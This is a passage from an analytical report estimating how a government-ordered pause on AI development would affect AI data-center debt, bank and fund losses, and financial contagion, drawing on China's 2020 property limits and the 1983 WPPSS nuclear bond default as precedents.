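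A strong tenant did not always make borrowing easy. In September, CleanSpark had to make large concessions to finance a data center it was developing for Meta, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Construction risk may help explain the difference. Morgan Stanley found that prices of debt secured on data centers moved mostly with news about permits, power and leases, and that debt on finished sites was less affected. By late October, at least 18 data center bonds and loans in the riskier part of the market yielded 10 percent or more.

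Borrowers also accepted shorter loans. Nebius took its 364-day loan while the market for speculative-grade bonds was waiting for the US midterm elections, according to *Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). Such a loan keeps construction going but increases refinancing risk, because the borrower must find new money within a year. According to Parekh, Nebius's chief executive said the company had raised perhaps 20 percent of the roughly $250 billion it needed for its planned sites.

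Corporate borrowing as a whole remained strong. By late October, companies had already sold a record amount of bonds for the year, according to *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026). The $63 billion financing for Anthropic's chips was also announced in October.

### Delays, but no reported defaults

No major AI borrower had reportedly defaulted by early December. On December 3, Schmedders still described default as a possibility. Private lenders may have let some borrowers pay late, but outsiders could not have known.

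Oracle came closest to withholding money. In September it sent a force majeure notice seeking to postpone payments on a large New Mexico data center that was running late, according to 金融界. This was not a default, because Oracle was claiming that the contract allowed it to pay later. But the notice led lenders to examine more closely the clauses that let customers delay payment or leave. One hedge fund turned down a deal because a party to the contract could leave if construction ran more than three months late. A lawyer had seen other deals in which customers could leave after a 180-day delay.

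Parekh cites a count from the Financial Times of at least 47 large American data center projects that were delayed, withdrawn or banned in 2026. Some met local opposition or could not get power, so the count does not measure how much construction the credit squeeze stopped. Delays can still cause financial trouble later. For example, Anthropic can leave its $45 billion contract with Nscale if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule.

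By early December, conditions had improved for stronger borrowers. AI shares rallied at the end of November, and EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported an estimate of $599 billion in AI-related borrowing for the year. If that estimate counted the same kinds of debt as Morgan Stanley's, companies had borrowed about $133 billion since the end of September, at a monthly rate nearly three times September's. The definitions probably differ, but borrowing had clearly resumed. Investors still considered CoreWeave risky, and its unsecured bonds still yielded about 15 percent.

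### How a pause would differ

During the squeeze, borrowers had trouble raising new money but kept collecting payments on existing contracts. A halt on running advanced models could cut off both new funding and those payments at once. CoreWeave could get around its high bond yields by borrowing against Meta's promise to pay, but that would be much harder if a government order might let Meta cancel its contract.

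A training cap or a construction ban would be more like the squeeze, because current income would continue while new funding shrank. Borrowers with unfinished sites, short loans and little income from other businesses would probably get into trouble first. Neoclouds with finished sites might be an exception during a construction ban.

The squeeze also developed slowly. Banks were struggling to sell loans by August, new borrowing slumped in September, and CoreWeave's bonds fell in October. PIMCO had time to find buyers for billions of dollars of bonds. If a government ordered a pause without warning, the pause could hit every AI borrower on the same day, and lenders who wanted to sell would have trouble finding buyers. Prices could then fall faster and further than they did in October.

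Exit clauses could make a sudden construction ban worse. A one-year ban would outlast both the three-month and the 180-day limits in recent deals, so customers whose contracts allowed it could abandon many projects at about the same time. Oracle's single notice worried lenders across the industry, even though it only sought to delay payments.

On the other hand, a construction ban would reduce the supply of new debt. In November, PIMCO predicted that investors would accept lower returns on AI bonds, relative to safer debt, as construction slowed and companies sold fewer bonds, according to 观点新媒体's *Pimco：数据中心建设放缓 AI债券利差或收窄* (2026). PIMCO still owned many of these bonds and would benefit, but its reasoning is plausible for finished buildings whose tenants keep paying. A ban would reduce supply much more sharply than the slowdown PIMCO expected.

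A pause could also have an end date, which the squeeze did not. If a one-year pause began six months into a one-year loan like Nebius's, the loan would fall due six months before the pause ended. A lender who trusted the end date could extend the loan for another year and charge interest for that year. If the pause were open-ended, the lender might demand repayment instead.

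## Who would bear the losses and whether they would spread

A pause could cost lenders a great deal of money without causing a financial crisis. If a pension fund loses 1 percent of its savings on data center loans, its members are a little poorer, but other businesses can still borrow and banks can still pay their depositors. The argument's third premise is that the damage would spread to people with no stake in AI. Whether it would depends mainly on how much the lenders have themselves borrowed and how quickly their investors can take money out.

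### Who holds the debt

Bond funds, insurers and pension funds hold the hyperscalers' unsecured bonds, which make up about half of the AI debt Hepp mapped. High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders hold the riskier layers, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The article covers the US Federal Reserve's first detailed examination of data center financing, in November 2026.

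High-yield bond funds buy speculative-grade bonds, and most let investors withdraw money on any day. Business development companies are investment companies that lend mainly to mid-sized businesses, and many of their shareholders are individuals. Private credit funds get much of their money from pension plans and endowments, which usually cannot withdraw it for years. These funds can wait for a pause to end if they have not borrowed much themselves.

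Life insurers have become important lenders partly because private equity firms bought them. These insurers sell annuities, which pay customers an income in retirement, and their owners invest the customers' money, often in private loans that the owners have arranged. The loans pay more than ordinary bonds, but the owners also earn fees for arranging them, so they have a reason to give the insurers more of these loans than an independent manager would. Customers who want their money early usually pay a charge, so a sudden rush of withdrawals is less likely than at a bank. If an insurer failed, state guaranty funds would protect many customers up to a limit.

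In his article for Chicago Booth, Hepp expects private credit funds and specialist AI infrastructure funds to take the first losses if investors sharply mark down AI companies. These losses would pass to the pension plans and endowments that invested in the funds, to insurers owned by private equity firms, and to a lesser extent to individuals with shares in business development companies. Traditional insurers and pension funds that hold senior debt would lose less, although the market price of that debt could fall a long way in the meantime.

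The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, spread across big technology companies, electric utilities, data center developers, SPVs and private credit funds, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The total is not adjusted for risk, so it counts a loan to Microsoft the same as an equal loan to a half-built data center campus.

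Furman's figures put large banks' capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, at about 13 percent. At that rate, they would hold about $130 billion against this $1 trillion. The true amount is probably lower because regulators require less capital for safer loans, but the banks could also draw on the capital they hold against their other business.

Shareholders of technology companies would also bear some of the losses. The Fed counted more than $2 trillion of guarantees and purchase commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, plus more than $1 trillion of leases that had not begun. These are the most the companies could owe, and the payments would be spread over many years. If Meta made up a shortfall at Hyperion, Meta's shareholders would bear the loss instead of the bondholders. A fall in its share price does not make a company default, so the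 loss would normally spread further only if the guarantor ran out of money.

### How banks pass on risk and get some of it back

A bank that arranges a large construction loan rarely wants to keep all of it. It can sell pieces to other lenders, as JPMorgan and MUFG tried to do with the $38 billion package for Oracle-linked sites. Once a sale is complete, the buyer bears the risk on that piece.

A bank can also keep the loans and pay a fund or an insurer a regular fee to cover part of the losses, in a deal called a synthetic risk transfer. The investor covers losses on a chosen group of loans up to a fixed amount, and often hands over that amount in cash at the start. The bank keeps its customer and can hold less capital against the loans.

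This protects the banking system less well if the fund borrowed the cash from another bank. Suppose the banks had kept the whole $38 billion package and paid a fund to cover the first 10 percent of losses, or $3.8 billion. The fund put in $1.9 billion of its own money, borrowed the other $1.9 billion from a bank, and has no other assets. (These terms are invented.)

| Loss on the loans | Covered by the fund's own money | Lost by the bank that lent to the fund | Lost by the original banks | Banks' share of the loss |
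|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% ($1.52 billion) | $1.52 billion | None | None | None |
| 8% ($3.04 billion) | $1.9 billion | $1.14 billion | None | 38% |
| 15% ($5.7 billion) | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion | 67% |

Banks as a group are therefore well protected against small losses but much less so against large ones. A long halt on running advanced models is the kind of pause most likely to cause large losses.

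Banks also promise to lend to the SPVs that own data centers. According to the BIS, these commitments could spread trouble to the banks if an SPV could not refinance, private lenders pulled back, or someone called on a guarantee. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says a fall in the value of AI assets would be unlikely to directly cause material losses at euro area banks, but it warns that the banks have strong links with funds, insurers and other non-banks that could lose more.

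A bank is most exposed to a pause just after it makes a loan, before it has sold the loan or bought protection. In August 2026, large banks were still looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of Oracle-linked construction debt. If a sudden ban had cut the value of that debt by a fifth, they would have lost about $10 billion. That would be a large loss, but far less than the $130 billion of capital estimated above. It would matter more if one or two banks held most of the unsold loans.

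### Four ways losses could spread

Losses on AI debt could reach the rest of the economy through four channels: direct losses, dependence on the same customer, forced sales, and a withdrawal of new lending.

A direct loss spreads when a lender loses so much that it cannot repay its own creditors. How likely this is depends largely on how much the lender has borrowed. A private credit fund with no debt can lose every dollar without defaulting on anyone, although its investors would bear the loss. A fund that borrowed half its money would have to lose half its assets before its creditors lost anything.

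Lenders that depend on the same customer can lose money together, even if none of them owes the others anything. Anthropic's payments, for example, support the $98 billion of chip financing arranged in June and October 2026, TeraWulf's buildings in Kentucky and, reportedly, CoreWeave's August loan. In a halt, all three could lose value for the same reason, as Schmedders warns, even though an investor who bought some of each might think of them as a chip lease, a property loan and a loan to a cloud company.

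Guarantees reduce this risk but also concentrate it, because investors in several of Anthropic's projects rely on the same two guarantors, Broadcom and Google. Similarly, hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet deals are making insurers and private credit funds more exposed to these companies, according to BIS economists quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026).

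Forced sales occur when investors have to sell assets quickly to repay loans or meet withdrawals. Suppose a hedge fund holds $50 million of AI shares, bought with $10 million of its own money and $40 million of debt. If the shares fall 5 percent, the fund loses $2.5 million, leaving $7.5 million of its own money. Its assets are now 6.3 times its own money, up from 5. To get back to 5, it has to sell $10 million of shares, about a fifth of what remains. Its sales lower the price further, so other funds may have to sell too.

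A fund that needs cash may sell whatever it can, including assets unconnected with AI. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that after a severe shock, global investors who had lost money on shares might sell government bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Such sales could raise borrowing costs for governments and homeowners. Hedge funds are likely sellers, because their borrowing relative to their own money is at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and a few funds account for most of the borrowing, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report.

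Lenders can stop making new loans even if they have not defaulted or sold anything. A business development company that loses money on data centers may stop lending to dental chains and machine shops because it has less money or its own investors have become nervous. Some of this pressure already exists. 樊 notes that by November, business development companies' prices had fallen, more money was leaving than coming in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. These limits prevent forced sales, but they leave a fund with little new money to lend and may make people reluctant to invest in similar funds.

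The effects of a pause on each channel can only be inferred, from the contracts and from the autumn's credit squeeze:

| Kind of pause | Direct losses | Same customer | Forced sales | Less new lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction ban | Mostly on half-built sites | Weak, because laboratories keep earning | Possible if chipmakers' shares fall sharply | Immediate for new sites |
| Training cap | Small at first | Strong if a large laboratory loses its funding | Likely if the cap surprises investors | Likely for training campuses |
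| Withdrawal of one model | Small | Limited to one laboratory's deals | Unlikely | Mostly affects that laboratory |
| Halt on running advanced models | Large once reserves and guarantees run out | Strong | Likely | Immediate and widespread |

Limits agreed among laboratories would resemble a training cap if they lasted, but investors would probably have more warning.

Forced sales would probably come first, because share prices would react to a pause order within minutes, while most borrowers could keep making payments for months. Financial trouble could therefore spread before any AI company defaulted, and contracts that guarantee rent for years would do little to prevent it.

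### How much spillovers add to losses

*Clouds of Credit* (Van Nieuwerburgh and Su, 2026) models how a missed payment spreads among AI companies. It maps the companies' financial obligations in mid-2026, then models a larger buildout in which debt pays for nearly 60 percent of the expansion.

*AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes two economists' model of what would happen if AI proved much less productive than expected. In one version, a company that was not paid could fail to pay others. When the economists removed these spillovers among key firms, private losses fell by roughly 30 percent.

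This means that if the companies' own problems caused $100 billion of losses, missed payments between companies would add about $43 billion, since the $100 billion would be 70 percent of the total. Most of the damage would still come from AI earning too little. The 30 percent covers only spillovers among key AI firms, not harm to unrelated borrowers, and the model does not estimate how likely such a slump is.

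Van Nieuwerburgh and Su also found that the obligations that existed in mid-2026 had substantial equity cushions, so owners would lose a lot of money before lenders lost any. The modeled expansion made companies more dependent on debt. A pause in 2027 would therefore probably hurt lenders less than the same pause several years later.

An ordered halt could cause larger spillovers than the model suggests, because a company can absorb only so much loss before its suppliers lose money too. Suppose a cloud company can lose $3 billion of income and still pay its suppliers in full. If one customer fails to pay $2 billion, the suppliers lose nothing. If three customers each fail to pay $2 billion, the company is $3 billion short, and the suppliers may lose that much. A halt on running advanced AI models would hit several large customers at once, so it would be more likely than one laboratory's failure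 to cause losses too large for such companies to absorb.

### How Hepp gets from stock losses to credit losses

In his stress test, Hepp supposes that investors turn against AI companies and wipe $10 trillion to $14 trillion off their market value. This fall is an illustration of severe stress, not a prediction. In this scenario, credit losses are $60 billion to $140 billion, no more than about 1 percent of the loss in share values.

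The credit losses are so much smaller because shareholders bear most of the losses and many borrowers can still pay. If Microsoft's shares lost half their value, Microsoft would still owe rent and still have the income to pay it. Hepp expects lenders to charge strong companies higher interest on new loans, but he does not expect many of these companies to default.

Weaker borrowers could get into trouble in several ways. An investor who borrowed against shares might have to put up more money if the shares fell. A company that borrowed against chips might be able to borrow less as the chips lost value. A data center developer might break the terms of its loan because its tenant's finances had weakened, or might be unable to refinance the loan when it came due.

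Hepp's map covers about $1,065 billion of debt, and the losses he estimates are about 6 to 13 percent of it. If none of those losses fell on the hyperscalers' $520 billion of bonds, lenders would lose about 11 to 26 percent of the other $545 billion. Even the upper figure holds only if most of the riskier debt is eventually repaid.

The map may already understate the debt. The Fed estimated in November that publicly traded debt connected with advanced computing had passed $1.1 trillion, excluding private loans. The Fed's definition may be broader than Hepp's, but if the same percentages applied to twice as much debt, the losses would be $120 billion to $280 billion.

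Hepp also thinks the losses could emerge quietly, because lenders can renegotiate private loans without telling the public. He therefore expects a series of failed refinancings, delayed projects and gradual write-downs rather than a sudden crash, which should make the losses less likely to spread. But outsiders would find it hard to tell how bad the losses were.

### Why Furman doubts there would be another 2008

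Furman compares the AI buildout to home construction before the 2008 financial crisis. Many people knew in 2006 that house prices might be too high, and a housing slump alone would have hurt the economy without causing a financial crisis. The greater danger came from mortgage-backed bonds, which investors treated as almost perfectly safe and used as collateral for overnight loans. When the bonds lost value, lenders stopped renewing the loans, and borrowers had to find cash immediately.

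Some firms that owned risky mortgage assets in 2007 had total assets worth 30 to 40 times their equity, or more. At 35 times, a 3 percent fall in the value of its assets would wipe out a firm's equity. Business development companies today have about one dollar of debt for every dollar of equity, so their assets would have to fall by about half to wipe out theirs.

The same ratio helps determine how much new lending disappears after a loss. Suppose a business development company has made $200 million of loans with $100 million of its own money and $100 million of debt. If it loses $10 million, it has $90 million of its own money. To keep the same ratio, its total lending must fall by $20 million, to $180 million. A firm with a ratio of 35 would have to shrink by $350 million after the same loss.

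A $140 billion loss, the top of Hepp's range, would reduce lending by $280 billion if it fell on lenders with a ratio of 2, and by $4.9 trillion if it fell on lenders with a ratio of 35. Lenders could soften either outcome by raising new money or accepting a higher ratio for a while. But the difference in ratios explains why a fairly small loss on mortgages did so much harm in 2008, and why a similar loss on data centers might do much less.

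Furman also points out that the lenders' own debts fall due at about the same time as the loans they have made, so they are less likely to need cash quickly. Households and banks are in better shape too. Household debt has fallen from a peak of 98 percent of GDP in 2008 to 66 percent, and debt payments from 16 percent of income to 11 percent.

Business debt and uninsured bank deposits, however, are higher than in 2007, and the stock market is worth 286 percent of GDP. Furman thinks the risks are small but growing as companies rely more on debt, and he says hidden financial problems are hard to model.

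Business development companies are also an unusually reassuring example. Life insurers typically owe far more relative to their capital, because of what they have promised policyholders. Suppose an insurer has $10 of assets for every $1 of capital and has put 5 percent of its assets into AI debt. If half of that debt became worthless, the insurer would lose 2.5 percent of its assets but a quarter of its capital. It would probably survive, but it might have to stop making new loans, and its policyholders might worry. The Fed also considers life insurers' borrowing high by historical standards.

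### Whether lenders are nervous about the right thing

Furman finds it reassuring that lenders are nervous. Investors demand a yield of about 15 percent on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds because they know it might default. A pause would hurt them, but they have already collected extra interest for taking the risk, and few would have planned their finances around being repaid in full.

The lenders may still be unprepared for a government-ordered pause. They worry mostly about weak demand, construction delays and too much borrowing, and some may have given little thought to changes in law. A high interest rate compensates them for losses whatever the cause, but lenders surprised by an order might withdraw from AI altogether.

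The debt that looks safest deserves more attention than CoreWeave's bonds. Investors treat the senior debt on Anthropic's chips and Hyperion's bonds as fairly safe because Broadcom backs the former and Meta the latter. If a pause revealed that a guarantee did not apply, investors would learn that debt they had thought safe was risky. By Furman's reasoning, financial trouble is most likely to spread when that happens.

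Even so, the comparison with 2008 has limits. Investors then used mortgage bonds as collateral for huge amounts of overnight borrowing, whereas Furman describes AI lending as mostly long-term bets made with little borrowed money. A failed guarantee would do much more harm if hedge funds or insurers began borrowing heavily against AI data center bonds.

### What worries central banks

In January 2026, economists writing for the BIS (2026) judged the risks to financial stability from the AI boom to be moderate. Concern has grown since. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed people in financial markets that autumn, 87 percent named AI a major risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the spring. The survey covered only 23 people, so the rise suggests a change in mood but does not measure it precisely.

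The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. It expects AI companies to borrow in more parts of the financial system in 2027, which would create more ways for trouble in one market to spread to others. Like the Fed's totals, the $4 trillion includes payments due over many years, so comparing it with ordinary debt would exaggerate the danger.

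Central bankers are especially worried that the risks are hard to see. Fed Governor Michael Barr warned that panic selling could get worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides", Lichtenberg reported. Suppose ten private credit funds report similar holdings, and investors learn that two of them have lost a third of their money on data centers. If they don't know which two, they may try to withdraw from all ten. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that complicated AI financing makes it harder for companies that trade with or lend to one another to judge whether the other side can pay, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

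These warnings are compatible with much of Furman's argument. The Fed called the American banking system sound and resilient, and the ECB described euro area banks as strongly placed to absorb shocks. The disagreement is mostly about funds and insurers, which regulators know less about. The BIS's *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), which covers one part of this group, found that a few large business development companies lend to many of the same borrowers, but that low debt and secured loans might keep losses from spreading.

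A market fall in November 2026 gives some support to the more optimistic view. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week. Hedge funds made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing, but the Bank of England found only limited effects on other markets. This was a fairly mild test, because Hepp's severe case is about three times as large and a pause could add defaults that did not occur in November.

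### How far stocks might fall in a pause

The severe fall in share prices that Hepp describes comes from a loss of confidence in AI, but one investor has built a public model of a pause. It assumes that an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, while companies can still run models roughly as capable as the best of 2026.

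In the central forecast, the S&P 500 index of large American companies immediately falls by 27.8 percent, or about $20 trillion. It is still down 17.6 percent a year later. The model divides the losses as follows:

| Part of the market | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | 69% | 64% |
| Chipmakers | 56% | 50% |
| AI applications | 44% | 34% |
| Hyperscalers | 34% | 24% |
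| Other companies | 12% | 1% |

The AI-related groups lose about $15.8 trillion at first, a little more than in Hepp's severe case. The other companies' quick recovery matters for contagion because it implies that investors would soon distinguish the businesses the pause hurt from the rest.

The length of the pause makes little difference to the immediate fall, which is 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year pause. This is because most of the lost revenue comes later, as AI grows more slowly under the rules that follow the pause. A promise to end a pause quickly might therefore reassure lenders, who need only their scheduled payments, much more than shareholders, who also care about growth many years away.

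These forecasts depend on bold assumptions. In the model, economic growth rises to 30 percent a year by 2040 if there is no pause, and investors in 2028 are assumed to expect this. If they expected much less from AI, they would lose less from a pause. In the central forecast, the market value of hyperscalers falls from $22 trillion before the pause to about $14.5 trillion afterward. The remaining value is still many times what they owed in 2026, so the fall alone would not threaten their bonds.

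A stock market fall could hurt the wider economy if it led households to spend less. Furman studied this separately and expects the effect to be modest, because households did not spend much more as share prices rose.

### How an ordered halt would change the credit losses

Hepp assumes that many strong tenants keep paying after AI shares fall. A long halt on running advanced models would probably cause more defaults than he allows for, especially among AI labs and neoclouds, and lenders would recover less from selling chips.

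Suppose borrowers defaulted on three-quarters of the $545 billion of debt outside hyperscaler bonds, and lenders recovered 40 cents on the dollar. The lenders would lose about $245 billion, nearly twice Hepp's upper estimate. If banks bore a third of that, they would lose about $82 billion, less than the $130 billion of capital estimated earlier. These assumptions are harsh, especially because the $545 billion includes some debt twice and Meta, Google and Broadcom would cover part of the loss.

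A training cap or a construction ban would probably cause smaller credit losses, because most existing customers would keep paying. If half-built sites carried $100 billion of debt and lenders lost half of it, they would lose $50 billion, just below Hepp's range. Nobody knows how much debt these sites carry, and the loss would be larger if a ban lasted long enough for tenants to cancel their leases.

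An order would also speed up events. Hepp expects lenders to recognize losses gradually, but after a sudden halt, investors in funds that allow withdrawals might take their money out before the funds reported any losses. Even a clear end date for the pause would not help a hedge fund that had to repay a loan the same day.

Some effects of a pause would help other borrowers. The Bank of England thinks the AI boom may be raising interest rates around the world, because AI companies compete with governments, households and other businesses for money. A construction ban would reduce that competition. The effect could be large because, according to the Fed, AI-related borrowing made up about 31 percent of the investment-grade bonds sold by American nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

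Private lenders might also gain on their loans to software companies. Business development companies have lent these companies about $115 billion, a fifth of all their lending, and the BIS lists generative AI as a threat to the borrowers' revenue. If a training cap delayed AI that could replace their products, software companies would have longer to adapt and repay their loans. A halt on running advanced models would help less, because many software companies now build those models into their products.

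A pause would reduce demand for loans as well as the supply. If the $245 billion loss fell entirely on lenders with a ratio of 2, they would cut lending by about $490 billion. But AI companies and their computing suppliers borrowed more than $680 billion in the first ten months of 2026, and a pause would make much of such borrowing unnecessary. Other businesses could therefore find it easier to borrow once markets had calmed down. In the first weeks, however, they might be unable to borrow, because frightened lenders would not immediately move their money from data centers to other businesses.

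## What happened when other debt-financed industries were halted

No government has halted a debt-financed AI industry, so the best evidence on defaults, contagion and rescues comes from other industries. In 2020, China limited borrowing by property developers, which revealed that the country's building boom depended on new debt. In Washington State, a public power agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983 after canceling two nuclear plants. In 2010, the US government stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The results ranged from a property slump in China that has lasted about five years to job losses in the Gulf that were much smaller than the industry had feared.

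### China's limits on property developers

Chinese developers commonly borrowed to buy land, sold apartments before building them, and used the buyers' money to keep construction going. On August 20, 2020, the housing ministry and the central bank met some of the largest developers and proposed to restrict their borrowing, according to The China Project's *China’s ‘three red lines’ policy to safeguard the property sector isn’t working*. The policy became known as the "three red lines". As Taipei Times (2020) described them, the limits were:

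- debt of no more than 70 percent of assets, not counting buyers' advance payments
- net debt no larger than shareholders' equity
- short-term borrowing no larger than cash reserves

Chinese property developers that crossed any of the country's "three red lines" faced tighter limits on new debt, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Stress in the Chinese Property Development Sector* (2021). Most listed developers had already crossed at least one line, and their net debt averaged about 1.4 times their equity, the Chinese business school CKGSB found in *The Three Red Lines*.

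Suppose a developer had $100 million of equity and $140 million of net debt. It could meet the second limit by selling $40 million of land to repay debt. But if many developers were selling at once, it might get only $30 million for that land. It would then have $110 million of net debt and, after the $10 million loss, $90 million of equity. Its ratio of net debt to equity would still be 1.22, so it would have to sell more.

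Developers had until mid-2023 to comply with the debt limits, according to the South China Morning Post. The Taipei Times wrote that concerns about the policy might be overstated, and in *China's three red lines*, the Swiss bank UBS called the limits good for bond investors. A developer with less debt is a safer borrower, but many developers had been repaying old loans with new ones, and the limits made that harder.

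Evergrande, one of the largest developers, defaulted increasingly often on short-term debt and investment products. In the second half of 2021, $6.69 billion of its debt fell due. According to *Evergrande and Beyond* (Wang and Yan, 2025), it narrowly avoided default twice, then announced on December 3 that it could not meet its obligations. That was about 15 months after the August meeting and a year and a half before the deadline.

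By November 2021, concern about Evergrande had spread to several other large developers, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. Country Garden, which had also attended the August meeting, later defaulted too, as the NUS Institute of Real Estate and Urban Studies' *Quantifying the spillover effects of real estate* notes.

Home buyers helped spread the damage. Anyone who paid in advance could end up with a mortgage and no home, so buyers had good reason to avoid developers that looked weak. Lower sales left developers with less money to finish homes they had already sold. Residential sales and housing starts both fell after the developers' cash problems became known, according to Bloomberg's *What China's Three Red Lines Mean for Property Firms*.

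Local governments, which sell land to developers, also lost income. Land sales brought in 2.4 percent of GDP in 2020 and 0.7 percent in 2025, according to the IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026). That is a fall from about 2.5 trillion yuan a year to about 1 trillion.

The three red lines were one of several causes. Banks had tightened mortgage lending, and sales were slowing before Evergrande failed. UBS had expected the weakest developers to struggle with or without the new limits. CKGSB puts more of the blame on the policy, arguing that regulators applied it so widely that the whole industry ran short of cash. The limits probably affected when Evergrande failed, and how many others failed with it, more than whether it failed.

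China began to reverse course within months of the default. The central bank eased monetary policy, and the Communist Party ordered more public spending early in 2022. By 2026, regulators had stopped asking several developers for monthly reports on the three limits, according to China Policy's *Red lines fade as 2026 real estate policy pivots to destocking*. But relaxing the rules did not revive the market. In February 2026, the IMF still considered a deeper property slump the main domestic risk to China's economy.

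The IMF wants China's central government to spend 5 percent of GDP, about 7 trillion yuan (roughly $1 trillion), on protecting people who bought unfinished homes, while letting unviable developers close. In an earlier report, quoted in The Unassuming Economist's *China*, the IMF said the authorities could contain the risks but faced a trade-off between financial stability and moral hazard, the danger that rescuing borrowers encourages others to be reckless.

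This case is the strongest support for the argument's second and third premises, that defaults would follow a pause and that they would spread. It is mixed evidence for the fourth premise, that authorities could not contain the damage at acceptable cost. China's economy still grew by 5 percent in 2025, so the authorities avoided a general collapse, but weak demand and falling prices have lasted for years.

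For AI, the closest parallel is a training cap that leaves current income intact but deters new funding. Even a cap with a long phase-in could cause early defaults, because lenders would pull back before the deadline. A neocloud like Nebius, which in autumn 2026 still had to raise most of the money for its planned sites, would be in trouble as soon as lenders decided those sites might never fill up.

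### The nuclear plants that utilities refused to pay for

Public utilities in Washington State set up an agency, the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), to build power plants. In the 1970s it began building five nuclear plants at once. Local forecasters expected electricity use to keep growing quickly, and the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power from the region's dams, warned utilities of shortages if they did not sign up for the projects.

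The cost of all five plants rose from an estimated $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body. Utilities raised their prices to cover the cost, which led customers to use less electricity than expected. Growth in demand slowed from 7 percent a year to 4 percent, and forecasters came to expect only 2 percent, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983).

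Plants 4 and 5 were in the most trouble. WPPSS had chosen to borrow money to pay the interest on the plants' bonds rather than charge utilities during construction. By its last bond sale for the two plants, in March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed went to interest. In May it stopped construction for what it said would be one year. Construction never resumed, and in January 1982 WPPSS canceled both plants, when one was 24 percent complete and the other 16 percent.

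A construction ban could do the same to some data centers, because a half-built site may not be worth finishing after a year or more of extra interest.

Bondholders thought they had protection against cancellation. Eighty-eight utilities had signed contracts in 1976 to pay their share of the costs "whether or not any of the Projects are completed, operable or operating". If one utility defaulted, the others had to take over part of its share. Repaying the bonds with interest would cost about $7.2 billion, and the utilities' payments were due to begin a year after cancellation.

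Many utilities refused to pay. Some put money into escrow, where WPPSS could not use it, while they and their customers challenged the contracts in court. In April 1983, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco calculated that WPPSS's reserve fund would cover the interest due in July but not the next payment, in January 1984.

On June 15, 1983, the Washington Supreme Court ruled in *Chemical Bank v. WPPSS* that the Washington cities and utility districts had never had the power to sign the contracts. State law let them buy electricity or own power plants. The court held that paying for a plant that might never produce electricity was not buying electricity, and that the utilities had too little control over the plants to count as owners. The contracts were therefore void, however clearly they promised payment. WPPSS defaulted within two months, which was then the largest municipal bond default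 in American history.

There had been warnings. When WPPSS sold the first long-term bonds, its lawyers had certified only 72 of the 88 contracts. Neither WPPSS nor Bonneville would let a court test the contracts before the utilities signed them. In July 1982 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, examined what would happen if a court released all the utilities from paying.

Plants 1 and 3 make a useful comparison, because WPPSS never finished them either but bondholders kept getting paid.

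| | Plants 1 and 3 | Plants 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share built when work stopped | About two-thirds and three-quarters | 24% and 16% |
| Who stood behind the bonds | Mainly Bonneville | 88 utilities |
| What courts decided | Upheld the contracts | Voided the contracts |
| What happened to the bonds | Bonneville kept paying | Default |

Bonneville could pay because it passed the cost on to its customers, raising its rates more than sixfold between 1979 and 1983. In 2020 it was still paying $87 million a year for the two unfinished plants. Even with Bonneville's support, WPPSS had to pay more than 15.4 percent interest on bonds it sold in 1981 and 1982, according to Financial History (2022).

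Some of the other bonds had cost $5,000 in March 1981 and sold for as little as $700 after the default, according to Time's *Whoops! A $2 Billion Blunder*. Many of the holders were retired. *WNP-2, securities fraud investigation are fired up* describes testimony that large institutions had sold their bonds to thousands of individuals before the default.

Sources disagree about how much investors recovered. The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* says about 10 cents on the dollar, while Financial History puts the legal settlements at $750 million, which is 33 cents for each dollar of the original $2.25 billion. The figures may be compatible, since $750 million is also about 10 percent of the $7.2 billion that investors would have received with interest. Investors waited years for the settlements, which covered claims that WPPSS, its advisers and others had misled them. A federal judge approved most of the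 settlements only in September 1989 (*In Re Wash. Public Power Supply Sys. SEC. Lit*, U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 1989).

The losses did not spread far. Before the default, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had warned of higher borrowing costs for other public bodies in the region and some harm to the municipal bond market generally. Peavy and Hempel (1987) later studied daily bond prices around the main events and found that WPPSS bonds fell, including those for the other plants. They found no effect on the general municipal market or on other public power bonds.

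One reason is that few of the bondholders were financially fragile. Insurers owned about 15 percent of the defaulted bonds, or roughly $340 million, but Aetna's $50 million holding was only about 0.1 percent of its investments. Individuals lost savings, but they had not usually borrowed to buy the bonds, so their losses did not usually pass to lenders.

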